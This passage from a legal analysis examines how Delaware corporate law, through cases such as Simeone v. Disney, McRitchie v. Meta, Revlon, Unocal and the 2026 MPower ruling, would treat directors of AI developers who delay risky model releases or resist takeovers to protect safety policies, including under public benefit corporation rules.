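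Disney stockholder Kenneth Simeone asked for the company's internal records, saying he wanted to investigate whether the directors had breached their duties. Vice Chancellor Will (2023) denied the request in *Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*. As Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) explain, she treated the choice to speak or stay silent on a divisive public issue as a business judgment. Disagreeing with that choice was not evidence of wrongdoing. She also found that the request served the purposes of Simeone's lawyers more than his own, a problem that Proskauer's *Delaware Chancery Court Rejects Books/Records Suit Against Disney* highlights.

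Disney's directors had not acted carelessly, since they held a special meeting about the company's response, according to Casebriefs' *Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*. Will wrote in the opinion that a board may decide that addressing the interests of its workforce is "rationally related" to building long-term value, in a passage quoted in Gershanik's *Disney’s Victory in “Don’t Say Gay” Corporate Records Dispute*. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some of them care a great deal about safety, so a developer's board could make the same argument about its own staff.

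*Simeone* concerned only a request for records, so Will did not have to decide whether the directors were liable. But a stockholder needs much less evidence to get records than to win damages, and Simeone did not have enough even to get the records.

The dispute resembles Anthropic's with the Pentagon, in which most of the projected loss also came from the government's reaction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but suppose an ordinary corporation had refused the same terms after the same threat. Directors do not act in bad faith merely by knowing how much money a decision could lose, and discussing the threat would make the board look better informed. The directors could argue that customers, employees and future regulators would trust the company more for holding its position.

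### Meta and the rest of the portfolio

Stockholders have also argued that directors must do more to protect the public. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors in 2022 over products that he said made money for Meta by harming everyone else. He relied on news reports about misinformation, criminals' use of Meta's platforms, and the company's internal research into teenagers' mental health.

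McRitchie reasoned that directors owe duties to stockholders, and that sensible stockholders spread their money across many companies, so their wealth depends more on the whole economy than on Meta. On this theory, if Meta earns an extra dollar by causing two dollars of harm elsewhere, most of its stockholders end up poorer. He concluded that the directors had a duty to consider that harm. He also argued that they had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and even outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth.

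The argument would apply well to AI. An index fund that owns Meta probably also owns the banks, hospitals and software companies that a dangerous model could help someone attack, so it might well prefer that Meta give up $3 billion. If McRitchie had won, directors might have owed diversified stockholders a duty to delay.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of the company the directors serve, not as owners of other shares, employees or members of the public. He showed that the Delaware Supreme Court has assumed this in decades of decisions. In *Revlon*, for example, the court faulted directors for protecting noteholders during a sale of the company, even though many of the noteholders had been stockholders only weeks earlier. Delaware courts also generally treat a director's large shareholding as a sign that the director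 shares other stockholders' interests, the opposite of what McRitchie claimed.

Laster took the harms seriously but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address them, because companies that disliked strict rules in Delaware could incorporate in another state. He preferred regulation, which Delaware law supports by forbidding directors to break the law for profit. A board that delays a model because a statute requires it therefore has a complete defense against a stockholder who objects to the lost revenue.

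He also cited an objection from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that a duty to stockholders' portfolios could encourage competitors with the same owners to produce less and charge more. A joint slowdown of this kind by AI developers might reduce the risk from advanced models while also working like a cartel.

Under the decision, Meta's directors cannot defend a delay only by saying that it makes their stockholders' other investments safer. They can still consider the public if doing so helps Meta. Laster called it a caricature to claim, as McRitchie had, that directors focused on a single company cannot consider wider harm. He wrote that a company that becomes "a pariah" by repeatedly harming society will not create durable value, so directors should take such harm into account.

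Stockholders who want more than this can change the charter. Laster suggested that a company could limit its own purpose, restrict its directors' powers or redirect their duties, and he drafted sample clauses that would favor diversified investors. He said only that a clause redirecting duties "would seem to" work. By the same reasoning, an ordinary corporation's charter could presumably bar it from releasing a model that fails a specified test. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide whether such an amendment passes.

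### Waste and exculpation

A stockholder who finds no conflict of interest and no failure to read the test results can still argue that the sacrifice was too large, a claim known in Delaware as waste. A decision is waste if it is so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This usually means giving away corporate assets for practically nothing.

Plaintiffs rarely prove waste. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court found that Disney had not committed waste by paying Michael Ovitz about $130 million in severance after 14 months as its president. Disney had a contract with him and had needed generous terms to hire him, although many people thought the deal was terrible.

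A 90-day delay is much easier to defend, because the company keeps the model, repairs it and sells it later. In 2021 Meta had revenue of $118 billion and spent more than $44 billion buying back its own stock, so even then $3 billion was only about 2.5% of its annual revenue. In 2022 Meta's board told stockholders that the company had spent $5 billion on safety, which McRitchie complained was too little.

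Directors would find it harder to justify shelving a model permanently, especially if the company had spent billions on training it. They could reasonably ignore that spending, because it is the same whether or not they release the model. The justification depends on whether they expected the future costs of release to exceed the future income. They might also recover some of the money by selling access to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A board would come closer to committing waste if it rejected every safe way to earn money from the model and gave no reason.

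The last barrier is the exculpation clause, which should spare Meta's directors from paying damages if they carelessly misread a safety test and delayed a harmless model for 90 days. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

That exception matters when directors openly pursue the wrong goal. In *McRitchie*, Meta invoked its exculpation clause, and Laster dismissed the suit but rejected that defense. He explained that if the plaintiff had been right about whom the directors had to serve, they would have "subjectively pursued the wrong objective," which could be bad faith. Directors who delay a model after deciding that stockholders' interests do not count could lose the clause's protection for the same reason. Laster added that the clause would not protect Zuckerberg as controlling stockholder.

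Executives have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies extend exculpation to senior officers, but only for direct claims, and a suit over lost revenue would be derivative. A chief executive who acted alone and carelessly in ordering the delay might therefore owe damages when directors who made the same decision would not. Officers may also have a duty to obey the board. An executive who secretly held back the model after the board voted to release it could breach that duty, even if the safety concerns were sound.

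### Two sets of minutes for the same delay

Consider the release-delay example at Meta, with a nine-member board like the one McRitchie sued.

In one version, the minutes record that the directors read the test results and asked how long a repair would take. They concluded that an early release could expose Meta to lawsuits, drive away business customers and invite harsher regulation. They expected a delay to cost $3 billion in revenue but thought a serious incident could cost more.

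Given these minutes, a stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose. The directors were informed, gained nothing personally and had an obvious business purpose. Under the business judgment rule, a court would not consider whether they overestimated the danger or ignored a quicker repair. Even if they had been careless, the exculpation clause would block damages. The court would probably not reach these questions, because the board would keep control of the claim when nothing here suggests that five of the nine directors faced a real risk of liability.

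Now suppose the minutes record the same test and the same vote, but different reasons. The directors state that the delay will cost Meta $3 billion, that the company will never recover the money, and that they expect no benefit in reputation, liability or regulation. They approve the delay because it will make humanity safer, and they say this is reason enough.

With these minutes, a stockholder would have a real case. A lawyer would quote Chandler on craigslist and argue that the directors had knowingly abandoned their duty to promote Meta's value. If a judge saw this as bad faith, the exculpation clause would no longer protect them. All nine directors might then face a substantial likelihood of liability, in which case the stockholder could sue without first asking the board. At Meta's 2021 profit margin of about one third, the lost sales would have earned about $1 billion in profit, although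 the stockholder would still have to prove how much of it the delay eliminated.

The directors would still have a decent defense. In *Shlensky* the judges found business reasons that Wrigley had not given, and a court could easily do the same for Meta. About 3.59 billion people used its platforms every month when McRitchie sued, so it is hard to imagine a disaster for humanity that would spare Meta's customers. But the directors have denied any benefit to the company in their own minutes, and a judge might be reluctant to credit them with a motive they had expressly rejected. The complaint would have a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, although none of the cases discussed here made a public company's directors pay for an ordinary decision about a product.

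Real directors would rarely leave such minutes. Directors who fear that a model could hurt millions of strangers usually also expect lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and they can honestly cite all of these as reasons. A stockholder would then have to plead specific facts showing that the business reasons were a pretense. The best evidence would probably be in the directors' private emails, which are now hard to get under section 220.

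## Company sales, takeover bids and conflicted controllers

The business judgment rule protects most release delays because they are ordinary product decisions by directors who gain nothing personally. In three other settings, Delaware courts make the directors of an ordinary corporation justify what they did.

| Setting | Test | What the defendants must show |
|---|---|---|
| The board sells control of the company | *Revlon* | They were well informed and acted reasonably to get the best value available for stockholders |
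| The board resists a bidder | *Unocal* | They had reasonable grounds, after a good-faith investigation, to see a threat, and their response was proportionate to it |
| A controlling stockholder or most of the directors have a personal stake in a deal | Entire fairness | The process and the price were both fair to the company and its stockholders |

### A higher bid from a careless buyer

In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had decided to sell the cosmetics company. They then favored one bidder over a rival that offered slightly more, partly to protect the company's noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for stockholders.

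This duty begins when the board decides to sell the company for cash or to hand control to one person or group, not when it merely receives an offer. A merger between two widely held companies that pays in stock usually does not trigger the duty, because the stockholders keep an interest in the combined business. The duty works differently in a public benefit corporation.

Suppose an AI developer's board has decided to sell the company for cash. One bidder offers $100 a share and would keep the company's safety testing, while another offers $110 and plans to abandon it. With 500 million shares outstanding, the second bid is worth $5 billion more.

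The directors would struggle to justify taking the $100. In the release-delay example, they could say that an accident might cost the company more than the delay. But after a cash sale, the old stockholders no longer own any of the company, so the buyer would bear the cost of an accident.

The second bidder's carelessness would still matter if it made the deal less likely to close, for example because regulators might block it. Suppose the shares would fall to $80 after a failed deal and the $100 bid is certain to close. Ignoring delay and break-up fees, the $110 bid is then worth less only if its chance of closing is below two in three. The directors could also value a bid lower if it paid in the careless company's own shares, since their stockholders would then bear part of the losses from its accidents.

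A stockholder who objected to the cheaper sale would ask for an injunction before it closed. An injunction would be much easier to get than an order to release a model, and more likely than damages. In *Lyondell Chemical v. Ryan* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an imperfect sale process is not bad faith, so an exculpation clause would protect careless directors. It might not protect directors who knowingly gave up $5 billion of their stockholders' money to benefit the public.

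Those directors could put the choice to the stockholders. Under *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), the business judgment rule generally protects a sale from later damages claims if a majority of disinterested stockholders approve it in a fully informed and uncoerced vote. The directors would have to disclose the higher bid and their reason for refusing it.

### What happened at Twitter

Legal scholars often use Twitter to show what a cash sale does to a company's stated values. Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation that described its purpose as serving the public conversation. In April 2022 Elon Musk, who owned about 9% of it, offered $54.20 a share in cash. The board adopted a poison pill the next day but agreed to sell ten days later, for about $44 billion. When Musk tried to back out that summer, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He completed it in October and dismissed about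 half the staff within days.

*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2023), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Anna Toniolo, found that Twitter's leaders negotiated large gains for stockholders and themselves but disregarded employees' interests and the company's declared mission.

*Revlon* explains only part of this. It gave the directors a strong reason to hold Musk to his price once they had agreed to sell, but it did not oblige them to sell. They could have kept the poison pill and waited. A board that cares about its safety policy should therefore think hard before agreeing to any cash sale, because its legal position is much weaker afterward.

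### Keeping a bidder away from a safety policy

The test for takeover defenses comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa had offered cash for just enough Unocal stock to take control and planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky debt, which pressured stockholders to sell early. Unocal responded by offering to buy back its shares from everyone except Mesa. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it.

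The Delaware Supreme Court said that directors could consider a bid's effect on customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. In *Revlon* it added that they could do so only if stockholders also got some benefit.

In a hypothetical case, a bidder that owns 9% of an AI developer makes a cash offer at a 30% premium and promises to immediately release a model that has just failed a safety test. The board responds with a one-year poison pill that dilutes anyone who acquires more than 15% of the company.

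The directors must first show that they reasonably believed the company faced a threat. Their best evidence would be the test results and an estimate of what an early release would cost in lawsuits and lost customers. They could then argue that the offer undervalues the company, or that stockholders might accept it without understanding the danger. Approval by a majority of independent directors would strengthen their case considerably.

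*Paramount v. Time* (1990) would help the AI developer's directors. Time's directors refused Paramount's cash offer of $200 a share because they preferred a combination with Warner, in part to protect the editorial independence of Time's magazines. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they did not have to abandon a long-term plan for a quick premium. The AI developer's directors would need to connect safety to the company's value in the same way. The craigslist directors failed to make that connection for their community-service culture.

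The directors must also show that the poison pill is proportionate. A defense fails if it forces an outcome on stockholders or makes it realistically impossible for the bidder to win a board election. Otherwise, it must still fall within a range of reasonable responses. An ordinary pill usually passes because the bidder can nominate its own directors, who would cancel the pill if elected.

Delaware courts have let boards resist takeover bids for long periods. In 2011 Chandler, the judge in the craigslist case, allowed the industrial-gas company Airgas to keep its poison pill against a $70-a-share cash offer that had been pending for about a year. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell to another buyer for $143 a share. A 90-day repair would need far less time than Airgas was given. But a pill cannot protect the policy from the company's stockholders, who may elect directors who want to release the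 model.

A board that tries to prevent this will meet more resistance. In 2021 the Court of Chancery struck down a pill with a trigger of only 5% that the pipeline company Williams had aimed at activist stockholders. More recently the court blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the control of Cloudflare's founders, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. It has also set a January hearing on Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares. Both disputes are relevant to founders who want to lock in a safety policy by locking in their own votes.

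### A founder with two AI companies

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court divided entire fairness into fair price and fair dealing, which covers how a deal came about and who approved it.

Suppose a founder is chief executive of an AI developer, holds 40% of its votes and owns all of a second AI company. One of the developer's models fails a safety test, and he persuades the board to delay the model's release by 90 days. He then sends the waiting customers to his other company, which takes in $1 billion from them.

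The delay may be justified, but he has still made money from it that the other stockholders do not share. To defend himself, he would have to show that the directors knew about his second company and could say no to him, and that the developer received a fair price for the customers, such as a referral fee. The failed test does not help him prove that the price was fair.

The board could avoid most of this trouble by having directors with no ties to the founder first decide whether to delay the model, then separately negotiate any arrangement with his other company.

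Defendants sometimes win under this test. Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity for $2.6 billion in 2016, when Musk had a large stake in both. Stockholders called the deal a bailout, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Tesla had paid a fair price, Teslarati reported.

### Tesla, Musk and xAI

The closest real case to this hypothetical also comes from Musk's other ventures. He founded xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which was then a Delaware corporation developing AI for cars and robots. In January 2024 he said publicly that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes.

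Tesla stockholders, including a pension fund for bakers and Teamsters in Cleveland, sued Musk and the company's board in June 2024. They accused Musk of draining Tesla of talent, resources and profit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes them as calling it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competitor with his board's evident approval.

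The claim relies on the corporate opportunity doctrine, which bars directors and officers from taking business that belongs to their company. Delaware courts ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectancy in it, and whether taking it conflicted with the person's duties to the company. Musk and the directors replied that Tesla had no legitimate interest in developing an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*. The answer could depend on whether one sees xAI as a chatbot company or as Tesla's rival for engineers and chips.

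No court has decided that question. Foley's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026) recounts that stockholders filed three suits against Musk in Delaware in the weeks before Tesla's vote on moving to Texas, the last a few hours before the vote. The same vote led Tesla to adopt a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. Musk's lawyers accused the head of the Court of Chancery of bias, and the judge later reassigned the cases by random draw.

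The new judge, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, dismissed all three suits on April 13, 2026, ruling that it was fair to enforce the stockholders' choice of Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court a month later (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). The appeal still appears to be pending as of early December. If it fails, the plaintiffs may have to sue in Texas, where Tesla could invoke its 3% ownership threshold.

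Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Tesla said it invested on the same terms as other investors, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). That is decent evidence that the share price was fair, but it has little bearing on whether Musk should have offered Tesla the whole business in 2023.

The suit does not concern safety, but a company's stockholders could bring the same claim against a founder who disliked its release policy, started a second company with a looser one, and moved the best researchers there.

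### The 2025 safe harbors

Delaware has since made conflict claims much harder to win. Before 2025, a controlling stockholder who received a special benefit from a deal usually had to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that courts would instead apply the business judgment rule only if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal and the other stockholders voted for it.

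Under the amended section 144 of the Delaware Code, either one is enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. The founder with two AI companies could use the committee route. The committee would need at least two directors the board had found disinterested, and the power to negotiate and to refuse. If its disinterested members knew the material facts and a majority of them approved the referral deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a stockholder could not get damages or an injunction for breach of fiduciary duty.

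The amendments also narrow who counts as a controlling stockholder. Someone with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board now needs at least one third of the votes as well as managerial power. The Court of Chancery had found that Musk, with about 22% of the votes, controlled Tesla for purposes of his 2018 pay deal. The Delaware Supreme Court restored his pay in December 2025 without deciding whether that finding was right, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. Under the new definition, 22% would not be enough. A founder below one third still owes duties as a director or officer, but the easier rules for director and officer conflicts apply instead of the rules for controllers.

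A 2025 Delaware law presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts." *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Will applied the presumption for the first time in June 2026 and dismissed derivative claims over pay because the plaintiff should have asked the board to sue. Because the same law restricted access to emails, stockholders must now allege more about directors' personal ties with less evidence.

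Section 144 now also protects controlling stockholders such as Zuckerberg, whom an exculpation clause does not cover, from damages for carelessness. They can still owe damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

A stockholder of Clearway Energy challenged the new law itself. Clearway had made an asset purchase deal with its majority stockholder in April 2024. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, but the other stockholders never voted on it, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025). Committee approval alone would not have restored the business judgment rule under the old law.

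The plaintiff in *Rutledge v. Clearway* (2026) argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief and wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) explains the justices' reasoning that the Court of Chancery can still hear these cases and that older statutes, including the one on exculpation clauses, also limit what it can award. The justices found that the legislature had clearly meant the changes to apply to past deals that were not yet in litigation.

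The safe harbors have limits. In August 2026, in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the Court of Chancery refused at an early stage to apply one to a deal whose approval process the plaintiff had plausibly challenged. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* attributes this to the requirement that directors act in good faith and without gross negligence. The court still dismissed the claims against all five outside directors because of the exculpation clause, leaving only the chief executive and the executive chairman in the case.

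Section 144 also leaves courts free to enjoin takeover defenses, so a board that adopts a poison pill to protect a safety policy still has to satisfy *Unocal*. The safe harbors don't depend on how a transaction affects safety, so a founder who profits from weakening a company's testing can use them as easily as one who profits from a delay.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think takeovers threaten any company with social aims. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they argued that public companies undergo "amoral drift," gradually giving up their social commitments even when most stockholders support them.

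In this argument, a bidder offers a premium because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. One stockholder would gain $2,000 by accepting but would give up $5,000 to avoid being responsible for the harm, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, avoiding responsibility is worth only half a cent to her, and she sells if holding out would leave her with less valuable shares. Other stockholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds.

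Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and adopt the harmful strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales add that boards believe they have a duty to maximize stockholder value, so companies shift toward the harmful strategy even without a bidder. On this view, a legal duty to take the highest bid completes that shift, because it stops directors from refusing on the stockholders' behalf.

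One reply is that the law is looser than this, because directors who have not decided to sell control can refuse a bid, as Time's and Airgas's did. Also, in a merger vote, unlike a direct offer to buy shares, the stockholder in the example gets the $2,000 only if the merger passes, however she votes. Her vote affects the money and the harm only if it is decisive. Otherwise, she can vote against the deal without giving up the premium. Hart and Zingales themselves favor letting stockholders vote on company policy. But Twitter's stockholders voted overwhelmingly to sell, so a vote helps only if enough stockholders care about the harm.

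Takeovers are also a remote threat to the biggest AI developers that are ordinary corporations. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies, and Delaware law does not require a controlling stockholder to sell. Microsoft is too large for almost any buyer. The argument applies better to a smaller developer without a controlling founder.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, raises a different objection, that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers with large equity stakes, whom it calls "superstakeholders," want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

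The main example is OpenAI in November 2023. Its nonprofit board had no stockholders and no duty to maximize profit, yet it reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive within days of firing him. Employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had promised them jobs. The employees also had a lot of money at stake. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

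This account of events is partly speculation, according to the chapter itself. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented a board that had barely explained itself. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that a board can follow its mission once stockholders have no power over it.

As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted could set easy targets. These awards also usually run for about three years, while some harms could take much longer to appear.

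Bebchuk and his coauthors' study of Twitter gives another reason to doubt that giving directors more freedom would stop the drift. Twitter's leaders had some room to bargain for employees and the mission, but the study found that they did not use it. They also stood to gain personally from the sale.

The Harvard chapter treats ordinary stockholders as a minor threat because OpenAI and Anthropic were private when it appeared. Anthropic's planned listing would give it the scattered public stockholders that Hart and Zingales had in mind, in addition to employees who already own stock.

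## What changes in a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary corporation can protect the public as long as they believe this will also help the company. In the second set of imagined minutes at Meta, the directors had a problem because they denied that it would. In a public benefit corporation, they could have cited public safety as a reason in itself.

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, in a short subchapter of its corporation statute. Lawyers advising PBC boards had little else to rely on until July 2026, when the student-loan case produced the Court of Chancery's first written ruling on PBC directors' duties. The directors in that case had not given up profit for the public's benefit, so the statute's wording is still the best guide to how a court would treat a costly safety commitment.

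Under section 361 of the Delaware Code, public benefit corporations (PBCs) remain subject to ordinary corporation law except where the PBC subchapter differs. Their directors still owe duties of care and loyalty.

### The stated benefit

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation meant to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner." The charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC, and it must name at least one specific benefit.

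The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. Its examples include artistic and technological effects. Reducing a negative effect also counts, so an AI developer could name preventing accidents with its own models as its benefit.

The statute does not define how specific a "specific" benefit has to be. Anthropic's commitment to developing AI responsibly gives its directors a lot of discretion. They could describe either releasing or withholding a medical model as responsible development.

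A PBC must conspicuously state its status on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. A stockholder who objected to the board spending money to benefit people other than stockholders could therefore hardly claim not to have known that it was allowed to.

### Three interests and no weights

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Directors have to consider customers and neighbors for their own sake.

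The statute does not rank the three interests or give a method for comparing them. In the release-delay example, it does not specify how large a risk to the public would justify giving up $3 billion in revenue, so two boards could make opposite decisions from the same test results and both comply.

But directors must balance all three interests, including the stockholders' financial interest. Directors who announced that they no longer cared about profit would violate this requirement as clearly as if they had said the same about safety.

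For a frontier model, the people "materially affected" could include nearly everyone, and they would not all want the same thing. A 90-day delay protects people whom the faulty model might have harmed, but it also keeps the model from a hospital that would have used it well, or from a security team trying to fix its software before attackers find the flaws. A board can therefore cite the public interest whether it delays the release or goes ahead early.

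### The PBC safe harbor

Section 365(b) frees directors from any duty to outsiders and also contains the PBC safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, a director satisfies their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Greco and Guarnera describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute. They cite a 2014 article in which Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued that the section would protect a board's good-faith balancing.

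Strine's phrase includes good faith, which the ordinary business judgment rule requires but section 365(b) does not mention. A court would probably find a way to deny protection to directors who had already made up their minds and staged a debate for the minutes, but the statute doesn't specify how.

The safe harbor also covers only directors. A chief executive who held back a model without consulting the board would have to rely on ordinary law.

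### Directors' own stock and good faith

Under Section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. This matters for AI companies because many of their directors own stock and could seem biased toward profit.

In the release-delay example, a director who owns 1% of the developer would have a share of about $3.3 million if an on-time release earned $330 million in profit. They could still vote for the release as a disinterested director. The exception might apply to a director whose preferred shares paid out first in a sale, and who therefore favored a quick sale that left other stockholders with nothing.

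Section 365(c) also prevents an unconflicted director's failure to balance from counting as disloyalty or bad faith under an exculpation clause. The same rule applies to indemnification, the company's power to cover its directors' legal costs and losses.

If a developer's directors spent months studying what a delay would cost but never asked who might get hurt, a court might decide that they were not properly informed and deny them the safe harbor. They would still owe no damages for the failure to balance if they had no conflict of interest.

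A company that wants its directors to take the balancing requirement more seriously can opt out of this rule in its charter, although directors might then be harder to recruit.

### A statement every two years

Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

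The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. An AI developer could measure itself by the number of safety tests it ran and report good results even if its models failed most of them. The statute does not require the company to publish the report, use an outside standard or get an outside certification, but the charter or bylaws can require any of these.

Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) warns companies not to treat the report as a marketing exercise, because it is a legal obligation and a chance for directors to show that they are doing their job. The report could also help a plaintiff. If a board reported that it tested every model before release, and a stockholder learned that it had not tested one of them, the report would supply the specific facts that complaints usually lack.

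### Easier to enter and easier to leave

In 2020 Delaware amended its subchapter on public benefit corporations to make the form more attractive. Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), which reproduces the bill's official synopsis, records a single vote against it in either chamber.

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a PBC | Two-thirds of the voting stock | A majority |
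| Giving up PBC status | Two-thirds | A majority |
| Stockholders who object to becoming a PBC | Could ask a court to value their shares and make the company pay, mainly in private companies | No special right |
| Failure to balance without a conflict | The charter could keep it from counting as bad faith | It does not count as bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise |

The old two-thirds rule also covered changes to the stated benefit, as the repealed text in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* shows. Shareholders with just over a third of the votes could therefore stop a company from giving up its public benefit status or weakening its stated benefit. Blocking either change now takes half the votes, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold for approval.

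The board must still propose the charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. The balancing requirement presumably applies to that decision too, so directors who want to abandon the public benefit would first have to weigh it. If they weighed it, the safe harbor would protect them.

A large stockholder who thinks a developer is too cautious may have better prospects pressing for a vote to give up public benefit status than filing a lawsuit. A company can also give up that status by merging into an ordinary corporation, and the 2020 amendments removed the two-thirds vote requirement for such mergers as well.

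### MPower's rescue

The July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students so they can attend American colleges. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), MPower seemed to be heading toward profitability in late 2024 but soon ran short of cash.

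Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. MPower's loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it had already failed to raise money by selling stock. Two of its lenders, the investment funds Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. MPower owed them about $109 million, and they also owned 25.5% of its common shares. Two of the company's nine directors were Tilden Park's choices.

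On January 30, a day before the deadline, the funds offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they wanted the right to convert the $109 million of debt into stock at $2.04 a share. The conversion price later rose to $2.25. At that price, the debt would convert into about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the $15.50 a share that investors had paid in 2021.

The board approved the outline of the deal the next day but kept the right to look for a better one. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board set up a special committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, told the adviser to look for financing that would dilute stockholders less, and gave potential bidders access to company documents until mid-March. Another group of stockholders proposed an alternative, but the complaint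 left out important details of it.

Holders of more than half the stock then objected in writing and demanded a vote. MPower's lawyers and chief executive had also recommended one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote, and Morrison Foerster notes that the plaintiffs never alleged that the company's governing documents required one.

The final agreement gave MPower a loan of about $28 million. If the funds converted all their debt, their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own about 2%. The funds could also fill seven board seats and veto mergers, new borrowing and changes to the charter.

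Holders of about 30% of the stock sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties by not looking hard enough for a better deal, and the funds of aiding and abetting that breach. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed both claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file them again.

### Why Revlon's aim did not carry over

Both sides agreed that the deal would have triggered the *Revlon* duty in an ordinary corporation because it handed over control. The plaintiffs wanted Cook to apply that duty, or at least a modified version, to MPower's directors.

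Like Laster in *McRitchie*, Cook separated the standard of conduct from the standard of review. He found earlier Delaware decisions "less than clear" about which standard *Revlon* governs. In some, the courts described a duty to get the best price, while in others they insisted that *Revlon* created no new duty.

He concluded that *Revlon* cannot apply to a PBC as a rule about what directors should do. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance price against two other interests, and the legislature made no exception for sales of the company, so they cannot make price their only goal in a sale.

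Part of *Revlon* may survive as a way for courts to check directors' work, because a sale of control can still tempt directors to favor themselves or their friends, even if the company has a public purpose. Cook suggested that a court might apply what he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny." According to the law firm Akerman, the court would then consider whether the directors' balancing "fell outside the range of reasonableness." Cook did not decide whether to adopt the test, but said in a footnote that the complaint would almost certainly have failed it.

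This reasoning would help a board choosing between the two hypothetical bids for an AI developer. PBC directors could accept the lower bid because that buyer would keep the safety testing, if they understood that the choice would cost their stockholders $5 billion and had a sensible explanation of how the public would benefit. Under enhanced scrutiny, a judge might examine that explanation quite closely.

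Some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" for this reason, according to Morrison Foerster. Like a poison pill, it can help a board resist a bidder that offers more money but does not support the company's mission.

### What "informed" and "sound judgment" meant

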